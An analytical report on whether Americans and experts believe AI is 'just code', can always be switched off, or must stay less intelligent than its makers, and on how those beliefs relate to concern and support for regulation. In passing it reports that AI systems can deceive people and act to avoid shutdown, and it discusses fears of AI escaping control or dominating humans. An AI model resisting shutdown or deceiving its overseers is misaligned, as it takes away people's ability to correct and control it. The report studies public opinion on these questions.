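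The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows how changing the code around a model differs from changing the model itself. In the official app, filters interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Running the model outside the app avoids those filters. But the model also learned in training to refuse or to repeat the party line, and that behaviour can't be removed by deleting a line of code. Because DeepSeek published the numbers that make up the model, outside groups could try to undo this training. Some trained the model further on uncensored answers, while others altered or removed the numbers most closely tied to censorship. Lin reports that both methods reduced the refusals and largely kept the model's other abilities. So people can change what a trained model does, but they do it by training and experiment, and they have to test the model afterwards to find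 out what they have changed.

The belief that AI "will only do as programmed" is misleading for language models. The instructions for training a model do not mention poetry or Tiananmen, so nobody can tell from them what the model will do. Even thorough tests of the model alone can miss abilities that it gains from other software. When researchers connected a model called Codex to genetics databases, the combined system, GeneGPT, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, compared with 0 to 0.44 for language models without such tools. Developers can't test a model with every tool that someone might later connect to it.

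Calling AI "just code" is most misleading when people conclude from it that AI can contain only what humans already know. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a professional would almost never have chosen. The move was highly effective, and professionals later adopted it. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It learned by playing against itself, as Samuel's checkers program had, and what it learned could not have come from any database of human play.

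Language models can also contribute to discoveries when developers combine them with a way of checking answers. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes solutions, a separate program scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as starting points for the next round. Researchers applied it to 67 mathematics problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The scoring program can be ordinary hand-written code, and its author doesn't need to know the solution, because recognising a good answer is often much easier than finding one. As Lin points out, the method works best where clear criteria exist. It helps much less with questions on which judges disagree, such as whether a policy is fair.

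Experts' lists of public misconceptions about AI can become outdated. An older quiz by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described in *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, marked 79% of 1,547 Americans wrong for believing that AI could write basic software by itself. Chatbots now do this routinely. Mistaken beliefs about how AI works stay wrong for longer than mistaken beliefs about what it can do, because its capabilities keep changing.

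Some people who say "it's just code" mean that AI has no mind. Lin agrees that current language models lack human-like understanding, unified intentions and conscious experience, but warns against concluding that they are therefore incapable.

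## Whether people think AI can be controlled or switched off

People who say that humans control AI can mean that its programming determines what it does, that someone can switch it off, or that governments and other institutions can govern the companies that build it. One of these kinds of control can fail while another works. For example, if a chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice that its developers neither wrote nor foresaw, its programming has failed to control it, but the company can still take it offline within minutes. If the company chooses to keep it running because it makes money, and no regulator has the power to intervene, institutions have failed to control the company even though the chatbot can still be switched off.

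The belief that control of AI is guaranteed is about programming and the off switch. Americans have much less faith in institutions, but someone who distrusts both Congress and AI companies can still be certain that an engineer could switch an AI off. CBS News (2026) found in May that two-thirds expected the federal government not to enact policies that would ensure appropriate use of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, cites a Pew survey from April 2025 in which 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

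Because of this, the word "control" in a poll can mislead. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked Americans why they considered AI unsafe, and one of the main reasons was too little control and regulation, which is a complaint about institutions. Futurism reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults in which 67% believed that AI will have consequences beyond our control. Mass unemployment would be such a consequence, even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

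### The polls of September 2026

Three national polls in September 2026 asked Americans about AI harming people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. This wording is close to a question about loss of control, since it leaves out harm that people do with AI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The question did not specify how AI might threaten survival, so some of the 73% who were concerned may have been thinking of misuse rather than AI that escapes control.

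A second question in the same poll asked respondents which of the two dangers concerned them more. Humans using AI to harm humanity was the greater concern for 52%, and autonomous AI agents doing so was for 33%. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. The 33% does not measure how many people fear loss of control, because those who fear both dangers were asked to pick one. But about half of Americans are more worried about a danger that an off switch would not remove, since the people doing the harm would control the switch.

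Politico asked more than 2,000 adults about likelihood instead of concern. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's. Seventeen percent of adults were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Like Quinnipiac's first question, Politico's covers misuse as well as loss of control.

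All three polls followed a run of alarming news. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive had called for AI companies to slow down together. Such news could have raised concern for a few weeks, but answers to Quinnipiac's question about whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives had barely changed since March.

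### Why concern is not expectation

A poll about concern cannot show how many people expect to lose control of AI, because concern also depends on how good or bad they think the outcome would be. Someone who gives loss of control a 5% chance may be very concerned because they think it would be so bad, while someone who thinks it 80% likely may be unconcerned because they expect machines to run the world better than people do.

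Questions about concern are a poor measure of pessimism, but they are a reasonable way to identify people who don't believe that human control of AI is guaranteed. That belief rules out even a 5% chance that AI will escape human control, so a person who worries about this presumably does not hold it.

The most useful question of this kind comes from Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025. Of the respondents, 21% were extremely concerned about "AI dominating humans", 20% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned and 25% not at all concerned, while 5% were unfamiliar with the topic. If everyone who expressed concern thought domination possible, at most about 31% could believe that control is guaranteed without contradicting themselves.

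The true share is probably lower than that, because people may have other reasons not to worry, such as thinking that AI will never amount to much or that any takeover is centuries away. But it could also be higher, because "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to an alarming phrase, and "dominating" could mean only that AI will be everywhere. If only the very and extremely concerned count as having ruled out guaranteed control, the maximum rises to 59%.

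Wanting control over AI is also different from expecting it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 Americans consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can want this because they fear losing control or because they are confident of keeping it.

### Polls that ask what people expect

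Pollsters rarely ask people whether they expect humans to stay in control of AI. A Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025 did, and 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced to control, though many answers were inconsistent.

California Insider, a news outlet, asked its readers more directly. About 11% believed that humans will be able to maintain control over increasingly advanced AI systems, 69% disagreed, and 20% were unsure or neutral. 76% also agreed that advanced AI will develop objectives that humans did not specify, which conflicts with the idea that programming decides what AI does. Agreement bias cannot explain the 69%, because these readers had to reject a statement to give that answer. Self-selection might explain it, because the respondents were readers of one outlet who chose to answer a survey about AI, and people who are worried about AI have more reason to do that. The figures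 are therefore weak evidence about Americans in general.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) had a better sample. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute published the results. Of those surveyed, 66% considered "AI systems becoming impossible to control" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% considered it a bad reason. This still doesn't measure whether people expect AI to become uncontrollable, because someone could consider that a good reason to stop and also think it will never happen. Respondents had also just read a description of superhuman AI that included planning able to "outmaneuver human organizations", which may have made losing control of it seem more plausible.

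In the same survey, two-thirds of respondents put the chance that advanced AI will cause significant harm to humanity at 61% or more if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Someone who trusts safeguards completely could give the same answer, because the question assumes that proper safeguards are missing. However, half of respondents expected companies to use only minimal safeguards when developing AI as capable as human experts. Many people may therefore think that control is technically possible but doubt that anyone will insist on it.

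Respondents to the survey said whether AI can already do various things, will be able to within some number of years, or never will. Fewer than half knew that AI can already take actions to prevent people from shutting it down. The rest did not necessarily trust the off switch, since some might have expected AI to gain this ability within two or three years. But people who have never heard of an AI system resisting shutdown have less reason to doubt that shutting one down will always be easy.

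People who knew more about AI's abilities were more concerned about controlling it. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can do now. Among those with high scores, 77% called uncontrollable AI a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those with low scores. Part of this link arises because the questions included whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to avoid shutdown, so people who had heard alarming news about AI scored higher.

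### The public and prominent AI figures

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 members of the American public with 100 people *Time* had named the most influential in AI in 2023. It concluded that the public fears AI getting out of control, whereas the influential figures emphasise regulation, seemingly to draw attention away from their interest in making money from AI.

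The part of this conclusion about the public is based mainly on a ranking of 40 goals, half drawn from fears and half from hopes. Participants imagined looking back from ten years in the future and chose, from each pair of goals, the one they wished society had spent money on. "Avoid letting AI operate without human oversight" came third and "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" sixth, behind such goals as upholding human rights and making scientific breakthroughs. Each participant judged only ten pairs, so each goal appeared in about 165 comparisons. That is too few to determine its exact rank, but both AI goals placed well above most of the others.

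Control was much less prominent when participants described their fears and hopes in their own words. The most common theme by far was fewer jobs, with 144 mentions, and loss of control was not among the five main themes. Participants wrote these answers before they saw anything by the prominent figures, and did the ranking after reading the views of at least five of them. Many Americans seem to consider human oversight important when someone brings it up, but to think first of their livelihoods.

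The contrast with the prominent figures is weaker than the conclusion suggests. All 40 goals, including those about oversight and the destruction of humanity, came from what those figures had told *Time*. The figures themselves never ranked the goals, and *Time* had tailored each interview to the person's own work, so an artist would have talked mostly about art. Their most common theme was also jobs. Someone who calls for regulation may also fear loss of control, since regulation is one way to prevent it. Although the study is good evidence that the public values oversight, it is poor evidence that the prominent figures care less about it.

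Its reference to "letting" AI operate without oversight also raises the possibility, missing from the other polls, that people might choose to give control away. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* likewise found people concerned about AI making important decisions without human supervision. If nobody supervises an AI system, people may not think to use its off switch, even if the switch works.

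### Experts who trust the off switch

Even some AI experts think AI can always be switched off. In Severin Field's survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 35% of 111 experts agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." All had graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and people in industry 2.71, both close to neutral, while AI safety researchers averaged 1.29. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent named the idea that people can turn off AIs that behave badly.

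Some of the experts who agreed may have been thinking of present-day AI. The statement is about "our AIs", and researchers can switch off a model running in their own laboratory. The word "always" includes the future, but the statement doesn't specify how capable the AI is.

Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for evaluating and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among experts familiar with the idea, 15% agreed with the statement about turning AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Only 23% of the sample, roughly 25 people, knew the term well or fairly well, so the 15% is about four people. The gap is still larger than chance would usually produce.

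The survey cannot show whether learning about scalable oversight changed these experts' minds, because nobody assigned them to learn about it. Researchers who already doubted the off switch had more reason to study ways of keeping control. Safety researchers, who would be expected to know the term, rejected the statement almost unanimously, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those with strong views on AI risk may have been more willing to take part.

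Experts who wanted to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists soon tended to agree that people can always turn AI off, averaging 3.4, while those who never wanted anyone to build it averaged 1.8. Trusting the off switch could make people favour faster development, or enthusiasm for AI could make them trust the off switch more.

As part of the survey, Field ran an experiment that randomly assigned the experts to read one of four passages, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and measured their beliefs before and after. None of the passages had a clear effect. This result doesn't support the idea that knowledge explains the gap, but it doesn't prove that knowledge makes no difference, because a few minutes of reading provides much less than a working knowledge of a field.

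### How common the belief in guaranteed control is

Several polls include an answer that a believer in guaranteed control might be expected to choose.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Not at all concerned about AI dominating humans | 25% |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Uncontrollable AI is a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI | 23% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Not so concerned or not concerned at all about a threat to human survival | 25% |
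| Politico, September 2026 | Very small or no risk that AI could destroy humanity | 22% |

The shares are similar, but they do not measure the same thing. Someone who holds the belief but fears misuse could be very concerned about human survival, and many people who are not concerned have never thought about control. Responses to Verasight's question, which fits the belief best, suggest that fewer than a third of Americans are sure that people will always control AI, and the share may well be under a fifth. The belief is probably less common than doubt that AI will ever become more intelligent than people.

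Trust in the off switch alone could be more common. Most Americans did not know that AI can act to avoid shutdown, and more than a third of Field's experts said that people can always turn AI off. A person can also say they worry about AI dominating humans, then assume that somebody would pull the plug if the next question mentions one. Only a representative poll that asked about switching off advanced AI, and let people say they were unsure, could show how many Americans believe it can be done.

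## Whether these beliefs lower concern about risk

People who are certain that engineers can always switch AI off have one less reason to fear it, but they may still fear other things about AI and so be no calmer than anyone else. Even if people with reassuring beliefs are calmer, those beliefs may not be the reason.

### What makes a danger frightening

Since the 1970s psychologists have tried to explain why people fear some dangers more than others that kill more people. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants rated each on nine characteristics, such as how new the risk was and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

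The ratings mostly varied along two dimensions, dread and unknown risk. Dread is high for dangers that could kill many people at once, that are usually fatal and that people fear on a gut level. Unknown risk is high for dangers that are new, slow to take effect and poorly understood. In later studies, Slovic and others found that lack of control was also part of dread. Slovic presented this research in *Perception of risk* (1987) as a way for officials to anticipate how the public will respond to a hazard.

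In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study online with 83 Americans and found nearly the same ranking of dangers. Dread had more influence than in 1978, and uncontrollability contributed more to dread.

AI was not on the list, but the theory suggests how each of the three reassuring beliefs should affect concern. The belief in guaranteed control should lower concern most directly, because it removes a source of dread. However, these studies measured personal control, meaning how far people could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". A driver has some of this control, but an airline passenger has almost none, and someone who trusts an AI company's engineers to switch off a dangerous system is like the passenger. Passengers can still feel safe if they trust the pilot. In the repeat study, each participant gave the least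 risky item a 10 and scored the others relative to it. Commercial aviation averaged 34, compared with 50 for motor vehicles.

People who believe AI is "just code" think somebody wrote every rule it follows, so they should see it as better understood and rate it lower on unknown risk. The effect may be only partial, because the questionnaire had separate questions on whether science understands a risk and whether the people exposed to it do. Someone can be sure that programmers know exactly what an AI system will do while having no idea themselves.

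The theory predicts very little about how the belief in the maker's superiority affects concern. None of the nine characteristics is about intelligence, so the belief could reduce dread only indirectly, by making a catastrophe seem less plausible. It might even increase concern by reminding people that AI is artificial. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* explains that people fear human-made risks, such as radiation from nuclear power, more than natural ones, such as radiation from the sun.

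These predictions also go beyond the theory, which was built to compare dangers, not people. It can explain why the average person fears nuclear power more than X-rays, but it does not show that people who consider nuclear power controllable fear it less than others do. To test the equivalent claim about AI, researchers have to compare people who hold a belief with people who don't.

### The reasons people give

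A simple first step is to ask people who see little danger for their reasons. In June 2023 a poll by Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk and 26% disagreed. The organisation then put the statement to a new sample, of whom 31.2% disagreed, and sorted their explanations into themes, allowing more than one theme per explanation.

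| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will be under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fears come from science fiction | 2.9% |

About 2.7% of all respondents, or some 30 people, therefore gave control as a reason. Rethink Priorities included people who expected governments to regulate AI in this group, as well as those who thought it controllable by nature. Adding everyone who said that AI cannot cause harm, usually because it has no feelings or consciousness, would bring the total to at most 4.3%.

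These figures probably understate how much the beliefs matter. Many of the people who said AI will not cause extinction gave no reason, and some of them may have had the off switch in mind. The statement also names pandemics and nuclear war, which prompted respondents to compare AI with them. Someone who assumes people can always control AI would naturally rank a pandemic above AI, and might then write only about the pandemic.

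A more serious gap is that Rethink Priorities did not sort the explanations of people who agreed with the statement. Some of them may also trust the off switch and still want governments to take the risk seriously. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether trust in human control is more common among those who rejected the statement. Respondents may also have been rationalising a view they already held. The organisation does not appear to have repeated the exercise, so its figures are early evidence from a period when most people were new to the subject.

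### Expecting smarter AI without worrying about it

In April 2023, many Americans who expected AI to overtake humanity were not worried about it, which suggests that their calm did not depend on confidence in human superiority. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults that month and weighted the results to match the population. It estimated that 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, yet 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects.

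At least 39% of Americans must have both expected AI to surpass people and hardly worried about it. Only 15% thought it "not at all likely" that AI would become more intelligent than people, the answer one would expect from someone who firmly believes that creators must stay smarter than what they create. Even if all of that 15% were unworried, they would be only about a fifth of the unworried.

People can consider something dangerous without worrying about it every day. But in the same poll, only 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. By the same arithmetic, at least 45% of Americans thought that AI might well surpass people but that extinction in that period was unlikely. Some of them may have expected AI to surpass people only after the 50 years, since the question about intelligence had no time limit.

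These beliefs had some connection to worry, but other expectations mattered more. Worry was most strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good, less strongly with expecting extinction, and least with expecting superhuman intelligence. Rethink Priorities suggested that harms such as job losses may be easier to imagine than extinction, and that a question about good and harm may capture how people feel about AI overall.

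Differences between groups are just as mixed. Older adults were more sceptical than younger ones that AI would surpass people and were also less likely to expect extinction, which fits the idea that such scepticism lowers concern. Women were also more sceptical than men, but they had more negative expectations of AI.

Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025 and found that worry had increased since 2023, though a majority still worried only a little or not at all. Over almost the same period, the share of Americans who told YouGov that AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than people barely changed, so the rise in worry did not depend on that group shrinking. By September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but people express more concern when asked directly about survival than when asked about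 everyday worry.

What people fear about AI helps explain why the three beliefs make so little difference to overall worry. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports an October 2025 study in which 403 Americans read about 16 possible problems and rated their concern about each. They were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. In all three, people use AI against other people, so believing that AI is "just code", will never outthink its makers and can always be switched off gives no reason to worry less about these problems.

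"Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh, close to most of the other problems. Its description was about algorithms that choose advertisements and videos, a much milder problem than an AI that resists shutdown. In a University of Zurich experiment covered by Neuroscience News, headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made people more afraid of such scenarios, but they remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses.

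In Travis M.'s study, participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI did not predict how concerned they were. Bryson Gillette's survey found that people who knew more about what AI can do were more concerned about controlling it. The two results are compatible because Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it, and asked about control in particular. A person may feel well informed about AI and still believe that it looks up its answers in a database.

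### Where experts and the public differ

In a German survey, academic AI experts saw less risk in AI than the public did, even though experts know that a trained model is not "just code" in the usual sense. If believing that AI is "just code" were what keeps people calm, the experts should have been more worried. The survey, reported in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,100 members of the German public and 119 experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person judged 15 of 71 possible developments over the next ten years. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated the risk of these developments at 35 on average and the experts at 19.

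Three of the developments bear directly on surpassing people or escaping their control.

| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 18 | −6 | 49 | 16 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |

The experts rated all three as less likely and less risky than the public did. This fits the idea that people who expect to keep control worry less, but it also shows that someone can expect to keep control without holding the "just code" belief.

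The experts also distinguished intelligence from control when rating risk. They rated AI that is more intelligent than humans as only slightly risky, at 16, but rated AI beyond human control at 44. The public rated both as clearly risky. Many experts seem able to imagine AI surpassing humans without much danger, provided that people stayed in charge. For people who think this way, confidence in human control could keep concern low even after they stopped believing that creators must stay smarter than what they create.

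The two groups differ in more than knowledge. The experts' median age was 36.5, against 51 for the public, and 93 of the 119 experts were men. The experts also work on AI, which gives them a reason to think well of it. Each expert rated 15 developments, so only about 25 experts rated any one development, and the expert figures for individual developments are imprecise.

Comparing members of the public with one another avoids some of these problems. People who thought the developments more likely also tended to see more risk in them, but the correlation was only 0.21 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), enough to predict about 4% of the variation in risk ratings. The 71 developments included harmless ones, such as AI becoming humorous, so the link may be stronger for loss of control alone.

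Experts' views on AI safety also vary with their beliefs about control. Field's survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found two broad outlooks, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent, and the two camps disagreed about how important AI safety is. This pattern would appear if trust in control lowers concern, but also if experts who find safety research uninteresting are quicker to accept that AI is a tool.

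*Why They Disagree* analyzes how guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, argued about AI from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted the guests' conclusions and the premises behind them, including some the guests left unstated. Two people checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

Guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When a pessimistic conclusion contradicted an optimistic one, the analysis traced the conflict to its root premises. About 40% of these root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and only 11% about values. Optimists and pessimists agreed that extinction would be terrible and mostly disagreed about whether and how it could happen.

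The analysis sums up the dispute as "Design versus Emergence". One side sees AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control what it does, while the other sees its abilities and failures as going beyond what people can foresee. This is close to the disagreement over the "just code" belief. Six of the optimists' chains of reasoning relied on the idea that AI lacks dangerous drives because it was designed and did not evolve. Ten relied on the claim that there is no plausible path to superintelligence in the near future, which does not depend on any belief about makers.

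Another optimistic argument also does not assume that people will stay smarter than AI. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argued that people's own AI assistants will protect them from manipulative AI, much as a spam filter does, and that these assistants will be at least as smart as the attacker. In a different episode, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever made to run for a century or more without a single bug.

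Podcast guests are mostly experts or people close to the field, and they have to defend their views at length. The analysis describes the arguments they gave, which may not be what convinced them. It shows that beliefs about design and control can support a calm conclusion about AI, but it does not show that these beliefs lowered anyone's concern.

### Experiments on AI that acts for itself

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* comes closest to testing whether a belief changes concern, with four experiments on a total of 2,702 American adults. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose their predictions after seeing the results.

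In the first experiment, 254 people read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In one version, Corion could never turn itself on and did not act independently. When a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, it stayed off until somebody needed another calculation. In the other version, Corion turned itself on, abandoned its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. Participants then answered questions about Corion and about AI in general, including whether AI may harm future generations.

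The descriptions strongly affected how autonomous people thought Corion was. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who read about the independent Corion rated its autonomy at 75 on average, and the others rated it at 12. Those who read about the independent Corion also thought AI was more harmful, but only by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The standardised effect, which divides the difference by the typical spread of answers, was 0.28. This means that a random person from the independent Corion group would see more harm in AI than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

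Two larger experiments varied both autonomy and sentience, the capacity to feel. Participants read that Corion had both, neither or only one of them. Describing it as autonomous again raised perceived harm, but this explained only 1% of the variation in answers among 741 people and 0.3% among 1,451. The standardised effects were roughly 0.24 and 0.11. Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm in an experiment that varied only sentience, but not in either of these two. Describing it as autonomous did not increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments.

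Because participants were assigned descriptions at random, the descriptions probably caused these differences, so seeing an AI system as independent probably does make people slightly more wary of AI. People's own beliefs may have a stronger effect, because participants read about one harmless assistant and then judged AI as a whole, and a few sentences of fiction are unlikely to displace long-held beliefs. But participants answered straight after reading, when the effect should have been strongest.

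The experiments also test the three beliefs only indirectly. People may still be able to turn off an assistant that can turn itself on, and neither version described Corion as smarter than its makers. The experiments had no comparison group that read nothing about autonomy, so they can't show whether the independent Corion made people more worried, the passive one calmed them, or both. Only the calming effect would show that a reassuring belief lowers concern.

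### Whether calm people adopt reassuring beliefs

Most of the evidence outside these experiments is correlational, and people could be unworried before they adopt the belief. Someone who has never worried about AI can easily come up with "you can just unplug it" when a pollster or a friend asks why. Turing suspected something similar in 1950 when he described people who hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful.

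*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists "mortality avoidance", the tendency to turn away from thoughts of death, among the barriers that keep people from engaging with warnings about extinction. A person who wants to stop thinking about such a warning has a motive to believe that people could switch a dangerous AI off. In that case, concern would lead to the belief, which would then remove the concern. The paper also lists exponential growth bias, which makes people underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. This bias could keep people calm about AI even if they held no beliefs about makers or control.

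A general liking for AI could also produce both the calm and the belief. Among the German public, Brauner and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between the risk and the benefit people saw in AI, though a powerful tool can be both very useful and very dangerous. The researchers suggest that people adjust their judgements to be consistent. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may therefore conclude that AI is useful, safe and under control without considering each separately. The correlation was weaker among experts (−0.30), so they may judge risks and benefits more independently.

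Researchers could separate these explanations by testing for effects in both directions. One experiment would give some people a good argument that advanced AI might resist shutdown, check that it had weakened their trust in the off switch, and then measure their concern. Another would make people feel better about AI without mentioning control, for instance with stories about medical advances, and check whether their trust in the off switch increased. If it did, feeling calmer would be causing the belief. Surveying the same people every few months would show whether trust or concern usually changes first.

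Rethink Priorities proposed a version of the first experiment in 2023, asking whether correcting misconceptions about control would reduce opposition to the extinction statement or whether the views are too deep-seated. People who rely on the off switch should become more concerned when they learn of its limits. Those who only cite it should give another reason instead, and the 2023 survey suggests they would have several.

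## Whether these beliefs change support for regulation

Reassuring beliefs about AI may affect which laws people want, even if those beliefs do little to reduce their overall worry. Someone who thinks AI only follows instructions will probably blame any harm on the "bad actors" who misuse it, as in the mindset the FrameWorks Institute described. If misuse is the only danger, the obvious policy is to punish misusers and leave developers alone. But someone with this belief could still support regulating developers, just as governments require brakes on cars even though a car does only what its makers and driver make it do.

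Confidence that people can control AI can also either lower or raise support for regulation. Someone who is sure that engineers can switch off a dangerous AI might see no need for a law, or might want a law that makes companies install an off switch, since such a law is useful only if control is possible.

Someone who thinks people cannot control advanced AI has a reason to support a ban, but might also give up. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), brought up the *Terminator* films and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He was describing his own powerlessness and may still want the government to act. But people who feel powerless may not bother to demand regulation.

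Many people who see AI as obedient may not blame its users. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. They found that 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33.3% disagreed. This is close to a direct measure of the "just code" belief, although some respondents may only have meant that a chatbot waits for a prompt. Yet 65.3% agreed that these systems should bear responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. At least 7% must have agreed with both statements, and about 27% would have if the answers were unrelated. Some of these people may have had the company behind the AI in mind, since people don't hold tools responsible for anything.

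### Support among people who know what AI can do

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey shows how policy views differ with knowledge of AI. Respondents answered Bryson Gillette's 16 questions about what AI can already do, which ranged from recommending films to resisting shutdown. About 24% scored high (12 or more), 61% scored moderately (8 to 11) and 15% scored low.

| View | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
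|---|---|---|---|
| Never develop superhuman AI, or not until it is controllable and safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| The same for AI as capable as human experts | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Accept development of superhuman AI under current conditions | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| The same for AI as capable as human experts | 18% | 16% | 21% |

High scorers were 23 percentage points more likely than low scorers to want superhuman AI prohibited or delayed. Most of that gap comes from ambivalent or unsure answers, which were 13 points more common among low scorers. Low scorers were only 10 points more likely to accept development as it is.

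These differences fit the idea that people who don't know AI can resist shutdown see less need to restrict it. But the score also counts knowledge of film recommendations and translation, so it can't show that knowing about shutdown accounts for them. The groups also differ in age and education. Almost half of the high scorers were 55 or older and 53% had a college degree, whereas 78% of the low scorers had no degree. The published comparison doesn't adjust for age or education, and people who opposed development under current conditions tended to be older.

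When Bryson Gillette asked about several approaches to developing advanced AI, low scorers gave the most support to slow, heavily regulated development and the second most to an immediate pause until companies prove safety. However, 39% of them also supported unrestricted development, and they most often chose technology companies as the decision-makers. Respondents could support more than one approach, so some low scorers may have agreed with whatever option they were shown.

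People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert resembled the low scorers, with 46% supporting unrestricted development. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported it. Teaching people about AI's abilities might therefore increase support for restrictions, but merely making them feel knowledgeable might not.

### Trust in AI's creators

The Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked almost directly about the belief in guaranteed control. In 2023, 27% of American adults trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of its current and future versions. That fits the concern polls, which put the belief at under a third. In the same year, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

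Both questions came from a supplement on AI's risks, safety and regulation, according to *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023). A questionnaire focused on AI's dangers may have made a ban seem more reasonable.

The closest later figure is for a different ban, on AI that can feel. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found that 66% supported such a ban in late 2024, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. These percentages exclude people with no opinion. In a second sample, from the recruitment platform Prolific, only 57% supported it. People in that sample had more experience with AI and saw less risk in it, even after adjustment for demographics. The choice of sample changed the result by 9 points, more than the apparent 8-point rise in support since 2021.

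Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the 2023 answers of 1,098 people to find what predicts support for regulation. They measured support for slowing AI development and support for bans separately, each as the average of three questions on a seven-point scale. They measured perceived risk as the average of four questions about extinction and about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations.

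Demographics and exposure to AI alone explained 8% of the variation in support for slowing down AI and 6% for bans. Adding trust in government, in AI companies and in AI systems raised these figures to 28% and 20%. Adding perceived risk raised both to 46%.

| Predictor | Slowing down, before adding risk | Slowing down, with risk | Bans, before adding risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
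| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
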